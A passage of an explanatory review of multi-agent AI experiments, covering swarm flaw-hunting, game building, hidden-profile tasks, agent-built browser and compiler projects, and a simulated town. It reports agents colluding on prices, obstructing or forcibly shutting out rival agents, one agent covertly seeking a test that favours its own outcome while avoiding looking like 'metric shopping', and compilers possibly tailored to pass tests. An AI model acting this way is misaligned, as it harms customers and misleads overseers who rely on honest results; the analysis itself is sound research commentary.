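The simulation also removes most of what made Claudius fail, such as colleagues who spend months inventing tricks and employees who turn up late. It removes the consequences of bad conduct too. Andon Labs doesn't list reputation among the influences on sales, and if reputation has no effect, an agent loses nothing by ignoring refund requests. The models also knew they were in a simulation, which makes their conduct weaker evidence of what they would do with a real supplier. Petersson doesn't think this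 excuses them, because nobody has shown that current models keep games and reality apart as reliably as people do.

Petersson's talk describes a way to bring the two kinds of test closer by turning the histories of Andon Labs' real cafés, shops and radio stations into repeatable tests. Petersson could then put a new model in a situation that a real customer created. After the model's first move, though, the record may no longer fit, because the customer was responding to a different agent. If the new model refuses a discount that the old one gave, somebody has to invent what the customer does next.

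## Agent swarms that hunted software flaws and built a game

An agent running a real or simulated shop can be judged by its bank balance, but a creative project has no comparable measure. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with both kinds of goal. In one, a swarm (a large group of agents working at the same time) looked for security flaws in software, which an evaluator can count. In another, swarms built a fantasy game, whose quality is a matter of taste.

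### Counting flaws

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, which asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that had no forum and searched only the parts of the code assigned to them.

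With Claude Mythos Preview as the model, the swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The swarm also used about four times as many tokens, so a fairer measure is the rate

r = F / T,

where F is the number of flaws and T the number of tokens in millions.

| | Flaws | Tokens (millions) | Flaws per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Swarm, all code | 266 | 27 | 9.9 |
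| Swarm, core code only | about 133 | 27 | about 4.9 |

The swarm's rate is three times as high as the independent agents' if every flaw counts. But roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, and Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in the core code. If only core flaws count, the swarm's rate is about one and a half times as high, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable.

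That seems fair, because 21 is a small count. If flaws turn up at random at a steady rate, 21 finds in 6.5 million tokens are compatible with a true rate of 2.0 to 4.9 per million, and the swarm's core rate is at the top of that range. However, the core rate is calculated from all the swarm's tokens, including those it used to search elsewhere. If it used half of them outside the core, its rate inside the core would be 9.9 again.

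In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson thinks the experiment suggests that swarms and individual agents find similar numbers of flaws after adjusting for tokens used, but this is true only of the core code. He adds that independent agents are well suited to flaws confined to one piece of code, since the agent with that piece can find them alone. He expects coordination to help more in real attacks.

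For making the 15 projects safer, the relevant rate counts flaws wherever they are. The core rate is better for judging whether talking to one another helped the agents, but it doesn't isolate the forum's effect, because the swarm could also choose where to search, ran for longer and had its own peer review. The comparison lacks a baseline of 45 agents with the same freedom and budget but no forum. I would expect those agents to report many of the same flaws as one another, because copies of a model tend to make similar choices, so the forum may have helped mainly by spreading the agents out.

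A threefold gain from communication alone would be surprising. When Kim and colleagues tested web browsing, which also involves searching many places, agents that exchanged messages as equals did 9.2% better than a single agent.

Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proposed rule, an evaluator can't attribute the difference between the swarm's 266 flaws and the independent agents' 21 to communication, because the independent agents had only a quarter of the tokens. But the swarm found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it would have found about 64 by 6.5 million tokens, perhaps 32 of them in the core. With the same number of tokens, the comparison is therefore 32 against 21, though the 32 is an estimate that assumes a constant rate.

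Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and Anthropic concludes that the methods are largely complementary. The independent agents found nine flaws that the swarm missed, but they used 6.5 million tokens. With that many tokens, the swarm would find about 64 more flaws if its rate held. Running the swarm for longer looks like the better use of the money until that rate falls.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws there were to find. Biologists estimate the fish in a pond by marking a first catch and checking how many marked fish appear in a second. The formula is

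N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the two catches and m is the number in both. For the core code, this gives 133 × 21 / 12, or about 233 flaws, of which the swarm found a little over half. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the two searches were independent, and both probably found the easier flaws first.

All of these figures depend on the arbiter, an LLM judge. How far it can be trusted depends partly on how often it rejects bad submissions, which overall agreement with human reviewers can hide. As *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, a judge that usually approves work can look accurate when bad submissions are rare. For example, if 95 of 100 submissions report real flaws, an arbiter that accepts everything is right 95% of the time but catches none of the five false reports.

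The count also gives trivial and dangerous flaws equal weight, and finding a flaw makes nobody safer until someone repairs it. The count can still reveal differences between models. A swarm of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws, so unless its run was much shorter, the choice of model made a large difference.

### Twelve hours to build a game

The agents hunting flaws hardly depended on one another, so if one missed a flaw, the others' work didn't suffer. But in a game, the combat rules have to fit the character system, and both have to fit the map. Anthropic therefore asked swarms to build a text-based, open-world fantasy game playable in a browser.

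Each swarm had 10 to 80 agents and 12 hours to work. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and Mythos Preview. It also tried three prompts for organising the work. One told the agents to form teams. Another specified the teams, such as programmers, art directors and playtesters. The third made one agent chief executive and had the others take assignments from it.

All three prompts led to bad games. The games did not run at human speed, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic says that the models have poor taste in this area and still need a lot of human direction. Rating every game "bad" doesn't show which swarm did better, so the report compares how the swarms handled their code.

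One measure is the fraction of pull requests merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, and merging it adds the change to the project. In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Newer models merged most of their pull requests.

The other measure is code sharing, which is how far agents work in files that others also write. If pᵢf is the proportion of file f that agent i wrote, then 1 − pᵢf is the proportion that other agents wrote. Anthropic averages this second proportion over the files, giving more weight to files of which the agent wrote more:

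Sᵢ = Σf pᵢf (1 − pᵢf) / Σf pᵢf.

Suppose an agent wrote 90% of a file for the map and 20% of a file for combat. Its score is

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.25 / 1.1 ≈ 0.23.

An agent that works only in its own files scores 0, and one that makes small additions to other agents' files scores close to 1. A swarm's score is the median of its agents' scores.

The choice of weights greatly affects the score. The example ignores file length. If the map file has 100 lines and the combat file 1,000, the agent wrote 90 lines of the first and 200 of the second, so most of its work went into the shared combat file. Weighting by lines written would raise its score from 0.23 to 0.58. Both versions are valid, but the original measures who owns the files, while weighting by lines written measures where an agent's work went.

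A high score doesn't mean a good game. The formula is based on who wrote the code, not what the code does, so an agent that repairs another's combat system and one that ruins it can get the same score. The score also depends on how the agents arrange their files. If 80 agents each write an equal part of one huge file, each scores 1 − 1/80, or about 0.99, even though the file would be hard to maintain. If they sensibly divide the game into 80 files that fit together, one per agent, each scores 0.

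The merge fraction has similar problems. A spelling fix counts as much as a working inventory, and an agent can raise the fraction by making its changes small and harmless.

The experiment provides the best evidence that these measures don't track quality. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but their agents mostly kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge fraction and relatively high code sharing, and its games were poor too.

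Anthropic treats the low sharing as a way of avoiding coordination and compares it to people working in silos. That may be right, but human programmers also assign modules to separate owners to avoid conflicts. Without a measure of the game, it is hard to tell whether the agents were avoiding one another or dividing the work well.

It is also unclear whether using a swarm helped with this task. The smallest swarm had ten agents, so there is no single-agent game for comparison. AI Digest, by contrast, reran a few Village goals with one agent. A single agent with the whole budget might have made an equally bad game, or one whose parts fitted together better.

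### Asking players

Taste is measurable if enough people give their opinion. Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*, had coding agents build browser games from written specifications. People then played two games made for the same task, without knowing which model had built which, and voted for the better one. The researchers turned the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength β and assumes that

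P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βₐ − β_b)).

Two competitors of equal strength have an even chance of winning, and a competitor whose strength is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance. Each competitor's published score is its expected share of wins against an average opponent.

Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on automatic tests of whether their games met the specifications, with 59.8 and 59.4 points out of 100. But human voters clearly preferred Astra's games, which had an expected win rate of 69%, compared with 26% for Kimi's.

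The difference may come from how the agents checked their work. Kimi spent 63.5% of its debugging on checks that never displayed the game, while Astra spent almost 90% on full builds and live tests in a browser. But each model ran in only one scaffold, so it is unclear whether the model or the scaffold caused these habits.

Blind votes could have ranked the games in Anthropic's experiment, but they would not have shown whether any were good. Bai and colleagues let people vote that both games are bad, and count that vote as half a win for each. If voters judged both games bad in every pair, every swarm would score 50%, the same as if they had judged every pair equally good. An evaluator should therefore also report how often voters rejected both games.

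Their specifications were 2,500 to 5,100 words long, so the agents had less to decide than a swarm told to build an open-world fantasy game. A vaguer goal makes votes harder to interpret, because one voter may want an absorbing story and another may want a quick fight with a dragon.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* argues that software can check a well-defined rule but that claims about a player's experience require human judgement. By that standard, software could check whether a sword does the stated damage, but not whether anyone enjoys the fight.

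*SWE-Game* (2026) tested checks of this kind against 1,200 human labels from 100 games. The checks accepted 411 of 452 correct behaviours and rejected 705 of 748 faulty ones. The average of those two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 92.6%, compared with about 78.4% for a model that judged from video. Balanced accuracy would also be a good way to measure the arbiter in the flaw hunt, because an arbiter that accepted everything would score only 50%.

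### Many agents with the same idea

Anthropic also told each agent in a swarm to make "something impressive", without specifying what to make or whom to impress. More than half the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws pictures by calculating the paths of light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can translate its own source code into a form a computer can run. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects hit similar failures.

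Both projects are classic ways for a programmer to show off, so a group of human programmers might also have chosen them often. Anthropic expects that people would vary more, but this experiment included no human group for comparison.

Other tasks produced similar repetition. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that gave no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

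A count of finished projects would overstate what such a group produces. One alternative is the effective number of kinds,

D = 1 / Σ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the share of projects of kind k. In an invented group of 20 agents, six build ray tracers, five build compilers and nine each build something unique. The sum is 0.09 + 0.0625 + 9 × 0.0025 = 0.175, so D is about 5.7. The 20 projects offer about as much variety as six equally common kinds would. The figure depends on who does the sorting, because somebody could reasonably treat a ray tracer for glass and one for fog as different kinds.

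Researchers dispute the wider evidence that models resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models repeat themselves on open-ended prompts and that different models give similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that its test is too easy to pass. In their comparison, 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still exceeded the similarity threshold. But the original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so the objection weakens the finding without refuting it. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, and they leave open whether the hivemind effect is real.

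Using different models would probably help too. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), a study of 23 models in 13 languages, found an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. Human answers were more varied than the models' in every language. All the agents in Anthropic's experiments were Claude models, and the company expects mixed groups with different histories to vary more.

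Similar choices do more harm when agents share a resource. In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic saw a similar pattern in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The agents could communicate, but they settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another simultaneously, which ruined their scores.

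Similar agents can also do well at somebody else's expense. Anthropic set up groups of three to eight agents as rival sellers with identical costs and told each to maximise its own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny through a public list. As in Andon Labs' vending-machine contests, measuring success by total profit would reward the agents for overcharging.

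### Facts scattered across a group

A group should be most useful when its members know different things. Psychologists test this with a hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone has point to the wrong choice, and the right one becomes clear only when members share what each alone knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions of this kind, such as whom to hire or which property to buy. The agents discussed two options and then voted.

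Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Most groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because the shared facts misled them and discussion didn't correct the error.

The lone agent with all the facts gives an upper limit for the group's performance. Comparing the group with it shows how much was lost by having to pass facts around, but a real group may have no member who could know everything. The opposite baseline is an agent that has only its own share of the facts and talks to nobody. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, measured both baselines for people and for GPT-4.1 agents on three tasks.

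| Share of correct choices | Scattered facts, before discussion | Scattered facts, after discussion | All the facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion helped both groups, closing 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people, (38.5 − 12.5) / (60.4 − 12.5), and 31% for the agents. Whether discussion looks like a success or a failure depends on whether its result is compared only with the starting point or only with the ceiling.

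Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 tasks. Groups were right 30.1% of the time when the facts were divided among their members, while single agents given all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Larger groups did worse. Agents could use a fact once somebody had mentioned it, but they seldom asked what the others knew. Structured communication improved the results substantially, so part of the problem is how the groups talk. People have a similar weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of human studies in which groups spent much more time discussing facts that everyone knew than facts known to one member.

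These percentages don't show how often groups fail at ordinary work. The researchers generated most of the 65 tasks automatically and kept those that an agent could usually solve with all the facts but seldom without them. Work in most offices depends less often on a colleague's private knowledge.

A test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that even a gain over agents that never communicate can be misleading. Five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, each saw part of the evidence for a choice among four options. After debating, they were right 18.2% of the time, compared with 1% for a vote over 30 separate answers, which used nearly as many tokens. Although debate seems to have helped a great deal, both results were worse than the 25% expected from random guessing.

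He then replaced the agents' messages with messages from unrelated questions, and accuracy rose to 24.8%. In a real debate, an agent that favoured the wrong answer along with all four of its peers abandoned it 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when the messages were irrelevant. The debate with irrelevant messages used 48% more tokens, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the messages did more to keep agents in agreement than to inform them. A single copy of the same model, given all the evidence, was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens as the real debate.

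Listening more to one another only partly solves the problem, because some messages are false. Anthropic tested this with an agent that made decisions, such as choosing routes, based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might lie, but it could catch the liar by noticing contradictions. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy on the routes, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

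The two experiments penalise opposite mistakes. The lying scout will mislead an agent that believes everybody, and an agent that always follows the majority will ignore the colleague with the decisive fact. The AI Village's agents needed both kinds of judgement when they believed in o3's imaginary mailing list and dismissed the viewers who told them it didn't exist.

### Goals that cannot all succeed

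In the last experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to convert one shared piece of software, each to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Each instruction was clear on its own, but the agents could not all succeed, so a score for the group's success would have made no sense.

Anthropic instead classified 120 episodes per model by how the conflict ended. It could end by force, with one agent shutting the others out; by passivity, with all but one giving up; or by a truce that all three accepted. Some conflicts were never resolved. Every model obstructed its rivals at first, but 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce, while most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. With 120 episodes per model, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

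Classifying an episode as a truce describes how the agents behaved, and the software may be unchanged. If all three agents stop and ask a person to decide, none has done its task, yet this is probably what the person would have wanted. The classification also leaves out how the agents reached the truce. In some episodes with Mythos models, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. An evaluator who cares about damage done before the truce would have to record it separately.

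In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the software's performance in each language and let the winner keep it. In its reasoning, one agent looked for a test that the others would accept as neutral but that its own language would probably win. It also reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping".

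## A web browser and a compiler written by groups of agents

People broadly agree that a web browser should display web pages and that a compiler should turn source code into a program that runs, whereas judging a fantasy game is a matter of taste. In early 2026, the AI code editor company Cursor used hundreds of agents to write a browser called FastRender, and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini used 16 to write a compiler for the programming language C. Some programmers called the results milestones, while others downloaded the software and couldn't get it to work.

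### How the agents divided the work

Wilson Lin, the engineer behind FastRender, first let the agents organise themselves. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents of equal rank claiming tasks in one shared file, which each agent had to lock before changing. They often held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. Removing the lock reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts.

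Lin then separated planning from coding. *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the final design, in which a root planner is responsible for the whole goal but writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide it again. Workers each take one task, complete it in their own copy of the code, and send the planner a report that includes any concerns. They don't talk to one another. Lin also tried a judge agent, which decided after each cycle whether to continue, and an integrator, which checked everybody's changes. He removed the judge, and he removed the integrator because hundreds of workers were queuing behind it. In an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin says the number of agents peaked at about 2,000, with roughly 300 on each machine.

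Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a group of agents with no planner. A loop started a new session whenever an agent finished the last one. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, named after the task, in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. Most agents took whatever problem seemed most obvious, though Carlini gave a few of them standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation.

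Claiming tasks probably worked better for Carlini than for Cursor because each claim was a separate file. His agents blocked one another only if they tried to claim the same task, whereas Cursor's all had to wait for one file. But he doesn't report how much time his agents lost to conflicts, and he says they often had to merge clashing changes.

### Tests in place of a goal

Carlini asked the agents for an optimising compiler, written from scratch without dependencies. It had to be compatible with GCC, a widely used free compiler, and able to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. His prompt also told the agents, in effect, to keep going until the compiler was perfect. The agents judged their progress by running tests.

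A typical compiler test is a small program with a known result. The agent compiles the program, runs it and compares its output with the known result. The group's score is the share of tests it passes in a large suite. The agents can also divide the work by each taking a different failing test. The people who wrote the suite had already defined correct behaviour, so Carlini didn't have to.

He spent most of his own effort on the tests and their feedback. Agents would spend hours running tests, so he let them run a random 1% or 10% of the suite. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter checks.

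The arrangement failed when the agents had to compile the kernel, which was one enormous task instead of hundreds of small ones. All 16 agents hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this with a new test that used GCC as a reference. It compiled most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled by the agents' compiler weren't the problem. If it broke, the agent could recompile some of them with GCC and try again.

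This narrows the search quickly, because an agent that halves the number of suspects with each build needs only about log₂ n builds to find one faulty file among n. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an outside test of the compiler, counted 2,844 C files in the kernel version it used, which would take about 12 builds. Faults that appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together were harder to find, since 2,844 files make about four million pairs.

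The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most test suites. That pass rate could still leave many programs broken, because a program usually needs all its files to work. If each file independently had a 99% chance of compiling correctly, a program with 100 files would have only a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of working. Real programs should do better, because test suites include odd cases that ordinary code avoids, and Carlini's compiler handled several large programs, including the game Doom. The bigger problem is that the tests don't check some things, such as whether the compiler works on a different computer or whether another programmer can understand its code.

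The browser was a vaguer goal than the compiler, and Lin's agents had looser feedback. They could read the published web standards, see error messages from the compiler for Rust, the language they were using, and compare screenshots of their pages with reference images. Standards specify how a feature should work but not which features people need, so agents told to implement the standards spent their time on rarely used features.

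### A browser that didn't compile

Cursor announced FastRender on 14 January 2026. Two days later, a programmer using the name embedding-shapes tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. The programmer's post, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026), also reports that none of the last 100 commits (saved changes to the code) compiled cleanly. The post proposes a modest standard for success, that the browser compile and display a trivial page.

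Lin explained that he had allowed some errors on purpose. When he required every commit to be correct, one typo could stop the whole group, and many agents would rush to fix it. When he relaxed this requirement, errors appeared and disappeared at a steady rate.

A steady rate is compatible with a browser that never compiles. The average number of errors in the code at any moment is

L = λ × W,

where λ is the number of new errors per hour and W is the average number of hours each one lasts. The group made about 1,000 commits an hour at its peak. Suppose 2% of them introduced an error that took half an hour to fix. The code would then contain 20 × 0.5 = 10 errors on average. If the errors arose independently, the chance of finding none would be e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. At that pace 100 commits also cover only six minutes, so the check by embedding-shapes may have sampled one short period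 many times.

So the failed builds are weak evidence that the agents were working badly, but good evidence that Cursor announced the browser without first preparing a version that others could run. Lin later wrote that such a system needs a separate copy of the code, which an agent regularly cleans up for release. Lin also reports that hundreds of agents compiling at once overloaded the machine's disk, so embedding-shapes was probably wrong to suggest that the agents never tried to compile their code.

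By 23 January the browser had passed the proposed standard. Willison had tried it, and Lin showed him GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN pages that were usable but slow to load. JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, was switched off because an agent had decided its engine wasn't ready. According to Kapoor and colleagues, users also complained that the welcome page hung when they followed the standard build script.

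### A compiler that failed at "hello world"

Within hours of the compiler's release, somebody reported that it couldn't compile "hello world", the simple example program in its own instructions. figitaki (2026), in *Fix #1*, traced the problem to the compiler's list of places to look for standard files, which covered GCC versions 10 to 14. Recent Linux systems come with version 15 or later, so the compiler could translate the program but couldn't find a file that the program needed. A test suite that always runs on the same system would miss this, however many programs it contains.

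*CCC vs GCC* also tested the central claim, that the compiler can build Linux. The compiler translated all 2,844 C files without an error, but linking them into one program failed, with about 40,784 unresolved references. Carlini reports a kernel that boots, and this test shows that his result didn't carry over to an ordinary configuration on somebody else's machine. The failure doesn't refute his report, because he doesn't say how he configured his kernel.

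The most quoted results were about speed. The same author compiled SQLite, a popular database, with the agents' compiler. The resulting program gave correct answers but took two hours and six minutes, 737 times as long as the 10.3 seconds it took when compiled with unoptimised GCC. But one of the 42 database operations accounted for 7,432 of the roughly 7,560 seconds, and without it the ratio is around ten.

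The author attributes the slowdown in that operation to each step being several times slower, with the delay compounding over about a billion steps. But if each step takes 12 times as long, a billion steps also take 12 times as long, so the delay doesn't compound. The GCC version finished the operation in 0.047 seconds, which is too fast for a billion steps, so the two versions probably did different work. A compiler fault may have led SQLite to choose a slower method that still gave the right answer, in which case comparing answers would not reveal the fault.

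The slowdown was much smaller for another program that Gnanasekaran tested in *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, a simulator of a Turing machine, which is a simple theoretical computer. Compiled with Carlini's compiler, the simulator ran 2.76 times slower than with optimised GCC but 12% faster than with unoptimised GCC. Carlini had reported that his compiler's code was less efficient than unoptimised GCC's, so it did better on this program than he had claimed.

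### Two readings of the same results

Kapoor and colleagues think opinions diverged because neither project stated clearly what it was measuring. This is a little harsh, since Carlini called his project a capability benchmark and Lin said he wanted to see how far autonomous coding could go. But neither said beforehand what result would count as success. Lin's first report didn't warn that the browser wasn't meant for anyone to use, and he said so only after the criticism.

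The history of each project shows whether many agents can keep making progress together for days. Cursor's agents ran for about a week without intervention, and most of their commits didn't conflict. Carlini's agents went through nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks and ended with a compiler that could handle large programs. A missing file path or a slow database hardly affects the conclusion that agents can work together for this long.

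Outside tests matter more for judging whether the agents produced usable software, and the results are mostly unfavourable. Fortune (2026) called such projects buggy and incomplete, and Carlini said that his compiler couldn't yet replace a real one. Many of the faults concern requirements that the goals left out or included without a threshold for meeting them.

| Requirement | Browser | Compiler |
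| --- | --- | --- |
| Works on other people's computers | 34 errors when an outsider compiled it | Couldn't find standard files on recent systems |
| Speed | Neglected until Lin enforced time limits | From slightly faster than unoptimised GCC to hundreds of times slower |
| Memory | Some code leaked memory | Used 5.9 times as much as GCC to compile SQLite |
| Written from scratch | Borrowed a layout library and a JavaScript engine | Relied on GCC for part of the start-up code on ordinary PCs |
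| Easy to change | Outside rating of 1.3 out of 5 | New features often broke old ones |

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) used the company's own commercial tool to rate the browser among the 5% of systems that are hardest to maintain. The company estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. Lin says new agents can still understand the code and make progress. Both may be right if agents cope better than people with tangled code, but nobody has timed agents and people making the same changes.

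The borrowed code shows how an agent can follow its instructions without doing what the user intended. Lin had asked for a browser "from scratch" but never specified which libraries the agents could use. One agent added an existing JavaScript engine rather than wait for other agents to finish writing theirs, as human programmers also do.

Lin and Carlini do not mention security in their descriptions of the two goals. Fortune raises security as a general worry about autonomous agents. Carlini, who used to look for weaknesses in companies' products, is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally checked.

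### What the group contributed

The browser's size is poor evidence of what the agents achieved. Cursor reported over a million lines of code, Willison about 1.6 million, and Software Improvement Group over three million, though they may have counted different versions or files. Software Improvement Group estimates that people would need 110 years of combined work to write that much code, but this doesn't show that the browser needed so many lines.

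Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that embedding-shapes, annoyed by the publicity for FastRender, spent three days directing a single agent to write a browser. The agent wrote 20,000 lines of code that could display web pages. The code used no outside Rust libraries but relied on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison had expected such a task to need a large group of agents and millions of lines, but concluded that a basic version needed neither.

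This baseline is useful, but the conditions weren't equal. A skilled programmer guided the single agent, while Lin could only stop a run once it had started. FastRender's agents also attempted more, including their own JavaScript engine. The comparison shows that displaying simple pages isn't evidence that using a group helped. To find a benefit, Lin would have to compare the two on features that a single agent couldn't complete with the same budget. Software Improvement Group cites an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens for FastRender, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

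Lin started with single agents, one of which built a simple browser without JavaScript. He switched to groups because one agent would have taken too long to build a complete browser. He wanted ten times the computing to produce ten times as much "meaningful throughput", but the gain he reports is in tokens, which increased in proportion to the number of agents. Token counts measure how much the agents read and wrote, not their progress toward a browser.

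The compiler has no single-agent baseline. The agents shared code and task claims but had no other way to communicate, so the group's main advantage was probably speed. If all 16 worked continuously for two weeks, one agent would have needed 32 weeks to work the same number of hours. It might have produced a similar compiler, or a more consistent one.

The trouble with the kernel is better evidence of what mattered, because the same 16 agents stopped getting in one another's way and worked in parallel after Carlini changed the test. Much of the credit therefore belongs to him and to the people who wrote GCC and the test suites. Even Chips and Cheese, a hardware site that mocked the compiler, acknowledged the human effort behind a "very robust test suite".

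The agents also drew on earlier compilers through their training. Carlini calls the work a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access, but the model had already learned from published code. In his review *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the compiler Clang, finds a competent textbook design with nothing new in it. He thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of GCC and LLVM, another compiler project, into Rust. He doesn't object, since he learned from GCC himself, but it makes the compiler weaker evidence of what agents could do without earlier compilers to learn from.

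The model also mattered. Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but only Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile large real programs. He doesn't say whether the tests and scaffold stayed the same, so changes to them may explain some of the improvement.

### Later attempts

Lin corrected some of the omissions in a later run. He listed the libraries that the agents mustn't use, and they reorganised the browser into many separate parts. This left the code badly broken, but the agents got it working again within a few days. They also spent much less time waiting for code to compile, so the run progressed several times faster than before. Because the instructions and the structure of the code both changed, the speedup can't be attributed to either alone.

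Rebuilding existing software became a popular test. Kapoor and colleagues describe how an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a widely used framework for websites, for $1,100. He claimed in his announcement that the new version covered 94% of the original. Later reviewers found security weaknesses and doubted that the method would work as well where people hadn't already built such good tests and infrastructure. Kapoor and colleagues also mention MirrorCode, a project in which agents reimplement large programs.

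Even when tests are good, agents may learn to pass them without building the software that the tests are meant to check for. Lattner suspected this of Carlini's compiler because several of its design choices seemed aimed at passing tests, and he doubted that it would work well beyond them. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, looked for the same problem in Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote under a developer's supervision. Axon had been checked on only a small set of programs during development, so there was a real chance the agent had tailored it to them. Rinard found no evidence of this in the compiler or in an agent's later repairs to it. But parts of Axon are formally verified, and a mathematical proof of correctness is harder to satisfy by accident than a test.

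## Emergence World and its eleven indicators

Emergence World is a simulated town that the New York company Emergence AI launched in 2026. Its agents had no shared task, unlike the agents that wrote the C compiler, which had a clear task and large sets of tests. Each agent in the town had a role, a set of rules and an instruction to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment". There was no software or final bank balance to judge them by, so the researchers had to decide what a successful group would look like. They chose eleven indicators, and the world that does best on one sometimes does worst on another.

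### Earlier simulated societies

In 2023 researchers at Stanford created Smallville, a simulated town whose residents were language-model agents. Each agent stored its observations, rated their importance and periodically drew broader conclusions from them. The researchers wanted the agents to show believable social behaviour, such as forming relationships. In 2024 the company Altera AI ran Project Sid, which placed large populations of agents in the computer game Minecraft. These agents took up specialised roles, managed resources together and spread cultural norms, including a religion.

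*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Smallville experiment ran for one to seven simulated days and Project Sid for four hours, or 12 days inside the game. Each used models from a single developer. Emergence World's own experiment ran for 15 days in real time, with models from four companies.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that assist people from agents that interact with one another, either to do a task or to simulate human behaviour. People can judge how lifelike a simulation like Smallville is. Emergence World is harder to judge because its agents have no joint task. Resemblance to people isn't the standard either, since the prompt describes them as AI agents in "an agent civilization".

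### Ten agents in a town

Each world had ten agents, more than 40 places and more than 120 tools. Some tools worked only in certain places, so an agent had to go to the library to do research and to the police station to file a complaint. The agents received live New York weather and news, and kept a log of events, a diary and notes on their relationships.

Each agent constantly loses energy and dies when it has none left. Recharging costs credits. Every agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its recent achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask another agent for credits, or steal them.

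Any agent can submit a proposal at the town hall, and if 70% of the agents vote for it, a separate administrator agent carries it out. A successful proposal can add an article to the constitution, register a new tool, or create or delete an agent.

Akkil and colleagues compared five worlds with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In four of them, all ten agents ran on one model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. The model was the only intended difference, although each agent's prompt also includes the name of its model.

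### What the indicators count

| Indicator | What the researchers counted |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Population | Agents alive at the end, and new agents created |
| 2. Public order | Successful punches, thefts and arsons |
| 3. Voting | Share of votes in favour |
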